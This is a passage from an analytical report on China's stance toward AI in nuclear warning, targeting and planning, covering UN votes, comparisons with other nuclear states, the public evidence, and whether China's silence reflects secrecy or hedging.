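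China's reason is harder to establish. RSIS writes that its reasoning was "similar" to that of the other nuclear states but quotes no Chinese official, and those states disagreed about what was wrong with the text, so the comparison doesn't narrow down China's reason much. China's delegate spoke on 30 October, but about a different draft, Japan's annual resolution on nuclear disarmament. China also did not speak about Mexico's draft when governments explained their votes on 3 November. It may have explained its vote on 31 October, the day the committee voted.

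In its speech on Japan's draft, China objected to turning nuclear transparency measures into uniform standards. It said that countries differ in the size of their forces, their policies and their security, and that each should take such measures voluntarily, in line with its own conditions. This argument would also apply to Mexico's request that nuclear states publish their policies on AI. It would apply less well to the request for information about implementation, which was already voluntary and had an exception for national security. China did not connect the argument to either request in that speech.

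China's abstention also does not reflect a general refusal to discuss military AI at the United Nations. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a separate resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. China is not among the ten governments that the United Nations lists as opposing it or abstaining. The United States and Russia voted against it. According to Bjertén and Varella, the American delegation had supported the previous year's version but now argued that trying to settle the future of AI at the UN would grossly violate national sovereignty.

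### Russia, India and Pakistan

The other nuclear powers outside the Western group are a better guide to what is normal. Russia told the 2026 treaty review conference that it ensures that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by its top military and political leaders. "The field of nuclear weapons" could include warning and planning, so Russia's statement may cover more than China's. But Russia didn't say which tasks it meant, and the "decisive role" could be only the president's.

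Russia also resists the terms a firmer commitment would need. In comments to the UN in December 2024, it opposed putting "meaningful human control", "traceability" and "predictability" into international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't clearly define them. China's foreign ministry has asked for AI that is traceable and predictable, so on this point China has been more willing than Russia to use terms that could support detailed rules.

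India's position resembles China's. Its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". This could include decisions to disperse or alert weapons as well as to fire them, but he did not say so. India said much more than China about its vote. According to the committee's United Nations transcript, India's delegate accepted that AI in nuclear command and control "raises questions" but said that the subject needed further deliberation, that AI might improve such systems, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology.

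Pakistan has gone further by supporting "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions", urging all nuclear-weapon states to do the same, and endorsing the Seoul Blueprint, which has broader wording. A state can therefore endorse the "informing" language without being an American ally or publishing much about its forces. But Pakistan abstained on Mexico's resolution. According to RSIS, it argued that the text left out risks outside command and control and did not account for differences in how nuclear states manage and disclose these systems.

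| State | Widest known wording on human control | Assembly vote on AI in nuclear command and control, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Informing and executing decisions | Against |
| Britain | Informing and executing decisions | Against |
| France | Informing and executing decisions | Against |
| Pakistan | Informing and executing decisions, through the Seoul Blueprint | Abstained |
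| Russia | A decisive human role "in the field of nuclear weapons" | Against |
| India | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Abstained |
| China | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Abstained |
| Israel | None listed | Against |
| North Korea | None listed | Against |

The middle column includes only wording that refers to nuclear weapons, so it omits China's phrase about "all relevant weapons systems". For the 2026 review conference, the Arms Control Association quotes or cites national reports by the United States, France and Russia. Its entry for China relies on Lima and the November 2025 white paper and cites no conference statement, though China may have made one.

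The comparison also leaves out some later events: the outcome of the review conference, the third REAIM summit and any vote in the Assembly's 2026 session, whose provisional agenda included AI in nuclear command and control. China may have voted on a new text or explained its position at that session.

### What the broader wording leaves open

China could still use AI in every task before a launch decision even if it had endorsed the Seoul Blueprint. The American formula also allows this, since it calls for human involvement but does not ban any software. Western governments want to keep people involved while remaining free to use AI, which is consistent with their objection that Mexico's resolution overlooked the technology's benefits.

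Human involvement can be minimal. Suppose a warning program flags 400 objects in an hour and an officer must confirm or reject each one, which leaves nine seconds per object. A human has selected and authorised every entry that goes forward, so the centre meets a fairly strict standard for having someone in the loop. The formula doesn't cover whether the officer can catch a mistake in the software.

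Another difficulty is that the American policy does not define "critical." Su and colleagues find that states in general have yet to settle which specific actions must stay under human oversight. They add that countries may understand "human control" differently, with some equating it with approval of every action and others with the power to intervene. In the case of the thousand plans, two American officials could apply the same policy and disagree. One could say that discarding 997 of the plans was critical to informing the president, and that an officer must therefore review the discards. The other could say that only the final briefing was critical.

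The wording also contains no information about actual systems. Britain's 2022 promise holds "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which leaves open whether Britain uses AI in them. It is also unclear from the US Nuclear Posture Review whether a machine-learning model processes data from American infrared satellites before it reaches the president. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the major nuclear-armed states were not actively discussing how to implement or enforce the principle.

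The broader wording, which promises human involvement in the work that informs a nuclear decision, gives legislators and foreign diplomats grounds to ask who reviews the rejected plans and how long an officer has to check a warning. Officials may refuse to answer, but they can't easily say that the question falls outside their promise, as a Chinese official who relied on the Lima sentence alone could.

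## What is known of Chinese AI in nuclear warning, targeting and planning

China is building the satellites, radars and missile silos that a faster nuclear response would need. Its armed forces are also buying AI to sort intelligence, combine sensor data and support commanders. There is good evidence for each of these efforts, but no good public evidence that China already uses AI in warning, targeting or planning for its nuclear forces. As Yuan (2026) writes in *China and AI-Military Integration*, public information on the subject is "hard to come by".

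Evidence of AI in a nuclear task must show that a system uses AI, supports nuclear forces and is in service. Most of the public evidence shows one of these things, and some shows two.

The sources differ in what they can prove. Beijing describes its own forces in official statements, usually in vague terms. A procurement record proves that a military unit ordered an item, but not that it arrived or worked. A technical paper shows what researchers attempted. A foreign government's assessment may draw on secret intelligence that readers can't check. The weakest evidence is an analyst's inference that a system may contain AI because it would benefit from it.

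### A larger force and an old list of goals

In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, the State Council described a nuclear force with "capabilities in strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, and rapid response". This passage, which Saalman quotes, establishes that Beijing wants its nuclear force to respond quickly, but it doesn't mention AI. The goals are also not new. *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges* (Kania, 2019) quotes a 2015 defence white paper with nearly the same list, so the 2025 wording reveals little about what recent advances in AI have changed.

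China's nuclear force has grown a great deal since 2015. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimates that China has about 620 warheads and is building about 350 new silos, 320 of them in three fields in the northern deserts. It counts 475 launchers for missiles that can reach the continental United States.

The main foreign government assessment is the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2025), an annual report to Congress. According to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025), the Pentagon put China's nuclear stockpile in the "low 600s" through 2024 and still expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The Pentagon also judged that China had likely loaded missiles into more than 100 of its new silos.

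These two warhead estimates are less independent than they look. The Bulletin's researchers could reproduce the Pentagon's figure from the forces they can observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads, about a quarter of the total, to the new silos. They found no widespread loading of missiles in commercial satellite images, though crews could have loaded them unobserved. American projections have also been wrong before. In 1999 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China would have more than 460 nuclear weapons by 2020, but in 2020 the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s.

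The Pentagon has not necessarily dropped the older claims that are missing from its 2025 report. Korda (2026) explains in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that the nuclear section is shorter because it concentrates on newer information.

A force with more launchers gives Chinese planners more to track, which is a reason to want software but not evidence that they use AI.

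### Early warning

The Pentagon has published more detail on early-warning counterstrike than on any other part of this subject. California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military* quotes the Pentagon's judgement that China "probably made progress" towards this capability in 2024. The Pentagon also estimated that China likely had five warning satellites by early 2025.

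The website of Andrew Erickson, a specialist on the Chinese military, repeats the Pentagon report's performance figures (2025). The satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command centre in three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then probably track the missile from thousands of kilometres away. If an attack takes 15 to 30 minutes to arrive, this would leave roughly 11 to 27 minutes to confirm the warning, decide and send an order. The Heritage Foundation gives the same satellite times, also qualified by "reportedly", but it takes them from the same Pentagon report, so it doesn't confirm them.

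Fast detection is not evidence of AI either, because warning systems existed long before machine learning.

The China Aerospace Studies Institute's 2024 report, as Saalman summarises it, describes a wider network of sensors. China is allegedly developing over-the-horizon radars, radars that detect stealthy aircraft, and others that detect low-flying cruise missiles. Staff at joint theatre command posts, which run operations in a region, would collect and analyse the data. The Joint Operations Command Centre in Beijing makes command decisions, and the lower command posts are underground, in road vehicles or in aircraft. Saalman, rather than the institute, infers that AI "would ostensibly" help the Rocket Force sift all this data.

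The evidence that China has adopted early-warning counterstrike as policy is weaker than the evidence that it has the hardware. In a 2021 exercise, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation. Chinese accounts didn't say whether the battalion had a nuclear role. The Bulletin's researchers think the silos, satellites and drills could just as well be meant to let China disperse its forces and launch quickly in a crisis, though not necessarily on warning alone.

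The closest thing to direct evidence of AI in warning comes from China's Air Force Early Warning Academy. Saalman, citing a South China Morning Post article from June 2022, writes that the academy has reportedly worked on using AI to predict the course of hypersonic glide vehicles. Software can extrapolate a ballistic warhead's arc from a few radar readings, but a glide vehicle can turn on its way to the target, so the defender has to guess its next move. A model trained on many simulated flights might improve that guess. If the method worked, leaders could learn whether a glider was heading for a silo field or an air base.

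This is a press report of research, so it belongs with the technical papers. It doesn't show that China has put the model into service, and the same forecast would also help air defences shoot down a conventional missile. Saalman cites the work in a passage on guidance for China's own gliders, but it is better evidence about warning than about guidance, because predicting where a glider will go is mainly a problem for the country under attack.

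Saalman reports that CASIC, a state-owned missile maker, began work in 2015 on deep learning for recognising targets and on sensors that combine data from several radars. At the 2018 Zhuhai air show, another state company, China Electronics Technology Corporation, advertised a missile-warning system that would fuse data from many sources and support "strategic counterattacks and anti-missile operations". "Strategic counterattacks" sounds like nuclear retaliation. But data fusion doesn't have to use machine learning, and Kania found little technical information beyond the advertising.

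Chinese experts have been fairly open about what they would want from AI in this area. According to China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, some expect it to screen incoming data and separate false warnings from real ones, giving leaders more time. Others object that the nuclear field offers too little good training data, and that an enemy could hide or reveal information to mislead a model. The objection about data is serious because no country has recordings of a real nuclear missile attack, so a warning model has to learn from tests, exercises and simulations.

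Kania adds that Chinese strategists seem to worry more about missing an attack than about responding to a false alarm, a danger they have less experience with than the Americans or Russians do. If engineers built that preference into a warning model, the model would catch more real attacks but also raise more false alarms.

### Intelligence, and what a contract proves

*Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 study by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the best-known study of Chinese military AI purchases. Most of the contracts Saalman takes from it date from 2020, so it is now a historical source.

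In one of them, a unit of the Strategic Support Force, which then handled space and cyber operations, ordered a multilingual text-processing system from a company called Nanjing Glaucus-Tech. This is a procurement record, and it is decent evidence that the Chinese military wanted AI to read foreign documents. To get from there to nuclear use, a reader has to assume three more things:

- the company delivered the system and it worked
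- the unit used it on material that matters for nuclear decisions, such as reports of American missile movements
- the results reached the people who advise China's leaders on nuclear use

The contract does not cover any of the three steps, so it gives no basis for estimating their odds. If each step had an even chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all three holding would be one in eight, but the real figure could be much higher or lower.

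Data fusion contracts are also weak evidence of nuclear use. In 2020 Strategic Support Force units and institutes of China's main space contractor ordered onboard satellite systems to analyse images and merge data from several sources. The systems could help find mobile nuclear launchers, but they could equally be used to follow warships or map floods.

Keyword searches for AI and "early warning" can also return systems unrelated to missiles. In November 2020 the Strategic Support Force reportedly bought an AI-based "early warning platform" from a company called EverSec, but the platform detects cyber threats.

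CSET has since published newer procurement research. Yuan cites its February 2026 study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, for a list of areas in which the Chinese military is increasing its efforts:

- decision support for commanders
- algorithms that predict how a situation will develop
- target selection, and tracking of moving objects at sea, in the air and in space
- tools that combine open-source text
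- cyber security and electronic warfare

Decision support and target selection are closer to nuclear planning than text processing is. Yuan writes that Chinese interest in AI covers both conventional and nuclear uses, but doesn't identify a nuclear customer for any item on this list.

These studies also rely on one another. Saalman takes most of her contract evidence from CSET's 2021 study, and Yuan cites both, so a single order from 2020 can appear in three reports and be mistaken for three separate findings. The Bulletin's researchers warn of the same echo-chamber effect in estimates of China's nuclear forces.

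### Targeting, and what "may" proves

Saalman's 2026 survey for SIPRI covers more Chinese systems than any other source here, from missiles and bombers to satellites and underwater drones. Many of its entries are inferences about where AI would be useful. Saalman writes, for instance, that the precision of the DF-26 missile "would be enhanced by AI pattern recognition" when it attacks moving ships. This is a sensible inference, since the missile has to find a ship and pattern recognition helps with that, but it would be equally true of a DF-26 that has no AI. Attacking ships is also probably a job for the conventional version of the missile.

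Other entries have similar hedges. The H-6N bomber "may have some level of AI inclusion", and the CJ-10 cruise missile "potentially incorporates" AI. Saalman found no mention of China's submarine-launched missiles in Chinese discussions of AI.

The executive summary makes a stronger claim than the body of the survey supports. In it, Saalman writes that China "has integrated" AI-related functions into the DF-26, radars, warning platforms and bombers, which suggests that these systems are in service with AI on board. Saalman does say at the start of the chapter that it covers systems with the strongest potential for AI, and that details of how they use it are not always available.

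The evidence on satellites is firmer. The Pentagon counts more than 510 Chinese satellites for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, according to SatNews' *DoD Report* (2025). Saalman, drawing on press reports, writes that China equipped its commercial Jilin-1 satellite with AI in April 2022, and that an AI-powered Chinese satellite tracked the American aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman the following month. If the reports are right, China has already used AI on satellites. They don't show a link to nuclear weapons, however, because a carrier is an obvious target for conventional missiles.

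The Jilin-1 software reportedly identified small objects with 95 per cent precision. If "precision" has its usual technical meaning here, about 5 of every 100 objects the software flagged were misidentified. The figure doesn't measure how many objects the software missed, which would matter greatly in a search for hidden missile launchers.

### Force management and option generation

China has officially outlined its alert system. In a report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in April 2026, which the Bulletin quotes, Beijing wrote that its nuclear forces keep "a moderate level of alert" in normal times and that the Central Military Commission orders any increase. Analysts have reconstructed six stages, from day-to-day readiness to a formal launch order. The Bulletin's researchers think China stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers, so a crisis would involve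 a lot of moving, checking and assembling. Software could help with that work, but neither the official description nor the reconstruction mentions AI.

The closest evidence concerns ordinary military support, and none of it describes a nuclear unit. Yuan lists predictive maintenance and logistics among the Chinese military's interests in AI, and Saalman cites a 2025 press report that the military was using models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, for non-combat support.

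In 2024, news reports described an American intelligence finding that corruption had left some Chinese missile silos with lids that didn't work properly. A program that forecast how many missiles could fire would have counted those silos as ready if it relied on the paperwork of the officers responsible.

The evidence on using AI to generate options consists of proposals and experiments. China Brief found that Chinese scholars writing in an academic journal in 2021 foresaw AI offering commanders possible responses to nuclear and non-nuclear threats. This shows that the idea was circulating, not that the military adopted it. China Brief describes Beijing as "opaque" about any specific plans for AI in nuclear weapons systems.

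Several military projects involve work similar to nuclear planning but are not labelled nuclear. Saalman lists a wargame simulator called AlphaWar, built by the military supplier DataExa, and a team at the military's Information Engineering University that reportedly uses AI simulations to "assist human decision-making". Researchers from the Strategic Support Force also tested an experimental military AI with two commercial language models, to teach it about unpredictable human enemies. Software that simulates a battle could also simulate a nuclear exchange, but none of the descriptions mentions one. Yuan reports that Chinese analysts still have fairly low trust in AI for nuclear command and want humans at the centre.

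The clearest link between AI and a Chinese nuclear weapons institution is at the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. The academy has published research on generative AI, on neural networks for imaging particles and on deep learning for simulating clouds of debris. These papers show weapons scientists working with AI, but on physics and materials rather than warning, targeting or strike plans.

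### Shared missiles, sensors and staffs

Even a detailed purchase order might not show whether software was for nuclear forces, because many Chinese units and systems have both nuclear and conventional roles. The Bulletin estimates that about 34 of the Rocket Force's 45 or so missile brigades have nuclear-capable launchers or will soon. Many of those launchers are for regional missiles with no nuclear mission.

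The DF-26 is the hardest case. Some analysts say crews can quickly swap its conventional warhead for a nuclear one, even with the missile already on its vehicle. The Bulletin's researchers doubt it is that simple, since the nuclear mission needs special equipment, software and people. But they say one DF-26 brigade, at Korla in western China, reportedly has both nuclear and conventional missions.

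If this brigade bought a program to assign its launchers to hiding places, the program would need road maps, fuel levels and the times when foreign satellites pass overhead, but not the type of warhead on each missile. The purchase order would describe vehicle scheduling and wouldn't show that some of the launchers might have nuclear warheads.

Sensors also have more than one use. An infrared satellite can detect a rocket's heat but can't identify what the rocket carries. The Bulletin's researchers note that China's warning network could also serve a future missile defence system, so a contract to improve the processing of its data could benefit two or three users.

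If the China Aerospace Studies Institute is right, theatre staffs handle warning data even though nuclear orders would probably bypass them. If a theatre staff used AI to combine radar data for ordinary air defence, the output could reach Beijing during a nuclear crisis, even if nobody had bought or approved a nuclear AI system.

There is also evidence that China separates nuclear from conventional communications. Kania wrote in 2019 that the Rocket Force had dedicated communications for its nuclear units, and that no nuclear unit was known to be on the integrated platform that links the services for conventional operations. China has rebuilt much of its nuclear force since then. If the finding still holds, AI is more likely to enter nuclear work through shared sensors and intelligence than through the channel that carries launch orders.

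The table below shows how much evidence there is for each task, and its right-hand column lists what is missing from the public record. American intelligence agencies may know more than the Pentagon publishes.

| Task | What the evidence supports with fair confidence | What nobody outside China has publicly established |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | The military has ordered AI to process text and analyse images | Whether the output reaches the people who advise on nuclear use |
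| Early warning | China is adding satellites and radars, and its researchers have reportedly worked on AI to predict glider paths | Whether AI helps to confirm an attack, and what rate of false alarms commanders accept |
| Force management | The Central Military Commission controls alert levels, and most warheads are probably in storage | Whether AI tracks nuclear units, disperses them or forecasts their readiness |
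| Targeting | China has put AI on satellites that can find and identify objects, including ships | Whether AI finds, selects or ranks targets for nuclear weapons |
| Option generation | Chinese scholars have proposed it, and military researchers use AI in simulations | Whether software drafts or ranks nuclear strike plans, and who sees the ones it rejects |

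## The case that the silence is ordinary nuclear secrecy

Outsiders don't know whether China uses AI to warn of a nuclear attack. They also don't know how well its warning radars work, who checks a warning, or what happens when a radar and a satellite disagree. On the secrecy view, AI is one more undisclosed detail of a subject China hardly discusses. In 2014, seven years before China's first proposal on military AI, The Diplomat's *China's Nuclear Modernization and the End of Nuclear Opacity* judged that China officially said less about the size, status and capabilities of its nuclear forces than any other permanent member of the UN Security Council.

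If China's silence on AI is ordinary nuclear secrecy, it is weak evidence of what China is doing in private. For example, if China commented on one in twenty details of its nuclear operations, an observer should expect silence about any given detail 19 times in 20, whatever China was doing. The view also has some direct support. The Washington Times reported in 2024 that, according to Chinese officials, even discussing AI in nuclear command with the United States would undermine deterrence.

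### Why a smaller force hides

Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, explained the reasoning to a Russian newspaper in October 2020. In *Director-General FU Cong's Interview with Kommersant* (2020), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he said "you can't expect China to be both transparent in doctrine and transparent in numbers." He called China the most transparent of the nuclear states on doctrine, because its no-first-use pledge is unconditional. But he said it needed some ambiguity about numbers to keep its deterrent effective, because its force was small, while the United States had thousands of warheads, was deploying missile defences and would not promise never to strike first.

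Ambiguity can protect a small nuclear force. For example, an attacker might have located 100 missiles, expect to destroy 95 of them and be able to shoot down the other five. A first strike might look feasible if those were the only missiles, but 20 warheads could get through if another 20 missiles were hidden. Even an attacker that doubts the extra missiles exist may be deterred if it can't rule them out. *Nuclear Weapons and China's National Security* (Niu, 2025) notes that some experts think China long relied on this "first-strike uncertainty" rather than on a force that was sure to survive.

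Software deserves similar protection. If a program assigned mobile launchers to hiding places, an enemy who learned the rule it followed could predict those places. An enemy who knew what data a warning model was trained on could look for ways to fool it. Jiang (2025), who has taken part in unofficial US–China talks, raises this worry in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* and proposes that both countries explore a promise not to attack each other's AI in NC3, including by corrupting its data.

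In its November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025), Beijing restated its general position that "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance" and that transparency measures should be voluntary. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control in 20 Years?*, takes this as a refusal to say more about China's capabilities or where it keeps its weapons. He also thinks that more openness would not necessarily be good news, because China might drop its secrecy as part of a move away from a defensive posture.

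This habit of secrecy also has historical roots. In 1963 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States tried to bring China into a partial test ban before it had tested a bomb. When China signed a comprehensive ban in 1996, it had carried out 45 tests and the United States 1,050. Wu (2025), in *Why Isn’t China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, argues that such episodes taught Beijing to see arms control as a tool the superpowers use to restrain it. It therefore puts its ability to retaliate, and "a high level of secrecy", ahead of reassuring others. An official who believes this would probably see a request for rules on AI in missile warning as another attempt to restrain China.

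Fu's argument depended on China's nuclear force being very small, and outside estimates of its size have roughly tripled since he spoke. Wu thinks China should now give more weight to reducing risks, but he also reports that its nuclear establishment still worries about surviving a first strike, because American weapons and missile defences are improving too. China has less reason for concealment than it did in 2020, but it still has some.

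Not everyone in the Chinese military accepts this secrecy. In 2007 an author from the missile force wrote in China Daily that "seclusion and excessive secrecy are but an expression of a lack of self-confidence". But he was asking for more openness about strategy, the kind of transparency Beijing already prefers.

### The other things China withholds

The table compares China's silence on AI with its treatment of other nuclear subjects.

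| Subject | What China says officially | What it does not say |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead numbers | It keeps its forces at the minimum level that national security requires | Any figure |
| Alert levels | Its forces keep "a moderate level of alert" in normal times | Which units are on alert, and how fast each could fire |
| Targeting | It has declared that its weapons are not targeted at any state | What it would strike in retaliation |
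| Command procedures | Command is "highly centralized", and units act on the orders of the Central Military Commission | How the commission would confirm an attack, or who would act if its members were dead |
| Early warning | It is improving its capabilities | How well the sensors work, and what counts as a confirmed attack |
| AI in warning, targeting and planning | Nothing specific | Whether it uses AI in this work at all |

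China also says little about the reasons for its nuclear build-up. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) describes the white paper as giving only a limited glimpse of them.

The last row fits the secrecy view less well than the others. China makes general statements about the size of its nuclear force, its alert status, targeting, command and warning, but withholds the details. It has not made even a general statement about AI in the work before a launch decision, unless the phrase "all relevant weapons systems" is meant to cover it.

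A defender of the secrecy view could reasonably reply that the Lima sentence is the general statement about AI, and that warning, targeting and planning are the details. But China has discussed both warning and targeting when AI wasn't the subject, so it doesn't always treat them as too detailed to mention.

The United States, like China, hides the software itself. In October 2025 RSIS found both countries opaque about AI in nuclear command and control, and asked whether they were paying too little attention or staying ambiguous to keep an advantage. Routine secrecy is a third possible explanation. It seems the most natural one for the United States, which has stated a policy but hides the systems the policy applies to.

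### The diplomats and the missile force

Nuclear secrecy may also apply within the Chinese state. The foreign ministry official who negotiates a text on AI may not know how the military checks a missile warning, and may have no authority to promise anything about it. If so, the silence reflects the limits of that official's job.

Some of the best evidence comes from "Track 1.5" talks held from 2004 to 2019, in which officials and officers joined scholars but spoke in a private capacity. Santoro and Gromoll (2020), both long-time participants, describe the talks in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*. Gromoll is a former State Department official. Officers from China's missile force did not attend the first few rounds. From the late 2000s they sat against the back wall and rarely spoke. Later they moved to the table and presented papers, some of which taught the Americans a good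 deal about the force's strategy and operations. No officers from the force attended the last round.

The American side wanted these meetings to lead to official talks, but Beijing refused for years, which was one reason Washington suspended the meetings. Chinese participants sometimes revealed that a subject was under review or in dispute in Beijing, though building that much trust took three to five years. Santoro and Gromoll point out that most of what China learned was already in American publications, whereas the United States had no comparable public Chinese material to consult.

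Li (2011), in *Promoting Effective China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dialogue*, attributes the missile force's reluctance to inexperience. China's nuclear weapons scientists had joined international discussions since the late 1980s, but the missile force's officers had no such tradition. The scientists used the Chinese word *weishe* to mean "deterrence", while the military used it to mean "coercion". Before each Track 1.5 round, the officers met experts from other Chinese organisations to compare positions. Li considers this a useful side effect of the talks, which suggests that such meetings were not routine.

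Institutions that disagreed about the meaning of "deterrence" could also disagree about "human control". A diplomat might apply the phrase only to the person who authorises a launch, while a missile officer might apply it to the whole chain from radar to launcher. Jiang wants China and the United States to tell each other how they define human control and what they do to maintain it. He adds that scholars know little about how far any country's military has applied AI.

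Official talks have been no more informative. In November 2023 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's head of arms control, led a Chinese delegation to Washington. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that the Americans hoped for more transparency about China's nuclear capabilities, and that a senior US official complained of learning nothing new. That could be because Sun didn't know the answers or because he had instructions not to share them.

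Two former US officials describe the same reluctance in the ChinaTalk podcast conversation *Nukes and AI*. Chris McGuire, who worked on the issue at the White House, says the Chinese are "rarely willing to say anything on nuclear policy". Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control on Biden's National Security Council, says getting the Lima sentence took a couple of years' work, and that the same sentence in two readouts counts as a win in US–China arms control. Neither man attributes the reluctance to a split between the foreign ministry and the military. But if it took that long to get a sentence about who makes the launch decision, the lack of one about early warning is less surprising.

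McGuire says the broader American sentence began with his own suggestion, in mid-2021, that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decision-making. Defense Department officials found the idea weird, and he thinks the language slipped into the 2022 review almost because they had bigger things to worry about. So a civilian official in Washington could start a nuclear commitment that the military had not asked for, which a foreign ministry official in Beijing probably could not do.

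The institutional argument is much weaker for China's leaders. Xi affirmed the Lima sentence himself and, as head of the Central Military Commission, had the authority to add warning or targeting. The State Council's white paper includes sentences about early warning and the commission's command. In March 2026 the defence ministry's spokesman objected to AI "excessively" affecting war decisions. Diplomats may not be so divided from the military either. In Pekingnology's *Senior ex-diplomat suggests fine-tuning China's nuclear weapons policy*, a retired arms control diplomat recalls telling military colleagues that together they would be invincible, although such remarks are common in speeches.

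The split between diplomats and military officers can explain why a Chinese negotiator wouldn't improvise a statement on targeting and why agreeing on one would take time, but not why the leaders above both groups haven't provided one.

### A commitment is not a disclosure

The main objection to the secrecy view is that China could make a commitment without revealing the facts about its forces that secrecy protects. It could promise that a person will confirm every warning of nuclear attack before the warning reaches China's leaders. An enemy who read this would not learn where a radar is, what a satellite can detect or what software the warning centre runs. The United States made its own, broader promise without describing its software.

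China has made promises of this sort about targeting, which is as sensitive as anything in nuclear planning. In 1994, China and Russia declared that they would not target their strategic nuclear weapons at each other. China and the United States made a similar declaration in 1998, and in May 2000 all five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would not target their weapons at any state. Niu writes that China pushed hard for the five powers to reaffirm this in their 2022 joint statement. None of these declarations revealed a target list, and the white paper, which lists the first three, mentions no accompanying inspections.

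Beijing has disclosed operational facts when it saw a reason to. China and Russia have agreed to notify each other of missile launches, and Beijing told relevant countries in advance about an intercontinental missile test in September 2024.

One reply from defenders of the secrecy view is that any statement about a specific task invites questions. Foreign governments would ask who the confirming officer is, how long he has to decide and whether anyone can verify the answers. China would then have to either refuse to answer and look evasive, or answer and reveal something secret. Its experience with technical exchanges gives it some reason to be wary. A programme of exchanges between Chinese and American weapons laboratories ended after a US congressional inquiry, the Cox Committee, accused China in 1999 of stealing nuclear secrets. Jiang, who wants both governments to do more, also concedes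 that his own proposals fall far short of credible and verifiable assurances.

Li considered a version of this argument in 2011, when some Americans thought the missile force was avoiding talks because it feared they would lead to demands for transparency. He rejected it because the weapons scientists had joined talks even though their work was equally sensitive and they faced the same foreign pressure. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the scientists started with technical topics such as the consequences of nuclear war, whereas missile officers could expect questions about operations.

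China's own record is stronger evidence against the reply. Beijing issued its no-first-use pledge, its targeting declarations and the Lima sentence even though foreigners can't verify any of them. When an interviewer asked Fu about an American claim that China might have 1,000 warheads, Fu said he was not in a position to confirm any figure and moved on. The government is used to declining questions, so it could also decline questions about its warning officers.

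The second reply is that a promise about AI in a task confirms that the task is being automated, but this depends on the wording. A rule that no AI output may count as one of two independent confirmations of an attack would suggest that China requires two, and that it has AI in its warning system or expects to. But the sample sentence about confirming warnings doesn't mention AI. Britain's 2022 promise did mention AI, without confirming that Britain used any. Beijing could also word a promise to cover any system it might build.

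Even the sample sentence reveals that information from the sensors passes through a person before it reaches the leaders, and an enemy could try to overload or mislead that person. This risk is real but small for a government that already advertises its centralised command.

Secrecy therefore explains well why China doesn't say what software it has, how it tests it or which units use it. It explains much less well why China hasn't promised, in one plain sentence, that people will check warnings or approve targets. The secrecy view gets some support from the fact that China made each of the targeting declarations and the Lima sentence jointly with another nuclear power. Beijing may make such promises only in exchange for the same promise from another country. But according to press reports, Washington was seeking a broader commitment on nuclear command and control before Lima, so China seems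 to have passed up a chance to make that promise jointly.

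## The case that China is keeping its options open

China has never promised, in one plain sentence, that people will check missile warnings or approve targets. Secrecy doesn't explain why, but hedging would. On this view, China's leaders have avoided the promise because they may later want to use AI in ways it would forbid. This would also explain why they accepted the Lima sentence, which covered only the launch decision, but stayed away from the broader Western wording, which also covered the work leading up to it.

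Yuan reports that some analysts think Beijing wants "maximum flexibility" in military AI while it competes with the United States. No Chinese official is known to have said this about nuclear forces. The argument that China is hedging therefore rests on its likely motives and on what its diplomats did in similar talks about autonomous weapons.

### Launchers that software could find

Many of China's land-based missiles are carried on trucks and survive by being hard to find. If a launcher moves every four hours and analysts need six hours to spot it in satellite pictures, it will be gone before they find it. Software that searched the same pictures in ten minutes could leave an attacker up to 3 hours and 50 minutes to strike.

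The attacker might not need nuclear weapons for this. A precise conventional missile can destroy a truck, and China's no-first-use pledge, read literally, would forbid a nuclear reply to a conventional attack. Yuan describes a Chinese worry that AI-assisted American surveillance could locate launch sites on land and at sea for long-range precision weapons to hit. AI could also improve American missile defences, which might stop some of the surviving missiles.

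In a 2018 report that Saalman summarises, researchers at Tsinghua University argued that the software could make China's retaliation less credible without finding every launcher. Their possible remedies included deception and attacks on the enemy's sensors. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper warned that drone swarms could slip through air defences and destroy China's ability to strike back, a result it called "unilaterally assured destruction".

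This fear gives China a reason to avoid limits on AI in early warning. If its missiles might not survive an attack, its leaders will want the option of dispersing or launching them before the attack lands. That requires fast warning, and the Jamestown Foundation thinks this gives Beijing more reason to use AI to process warning data. Keeping a promise to have a person check every warning would take time. The Pentagon's figures for Chinese satellites imply that leaders would have roughly 11 to 27 minutes after an alert of an intercontinental attack. A two-minute check would take 18 per cent of the shorter period and 7 per cent of the longer one. If a submarine fired from nearby, the check could take most of the time available.

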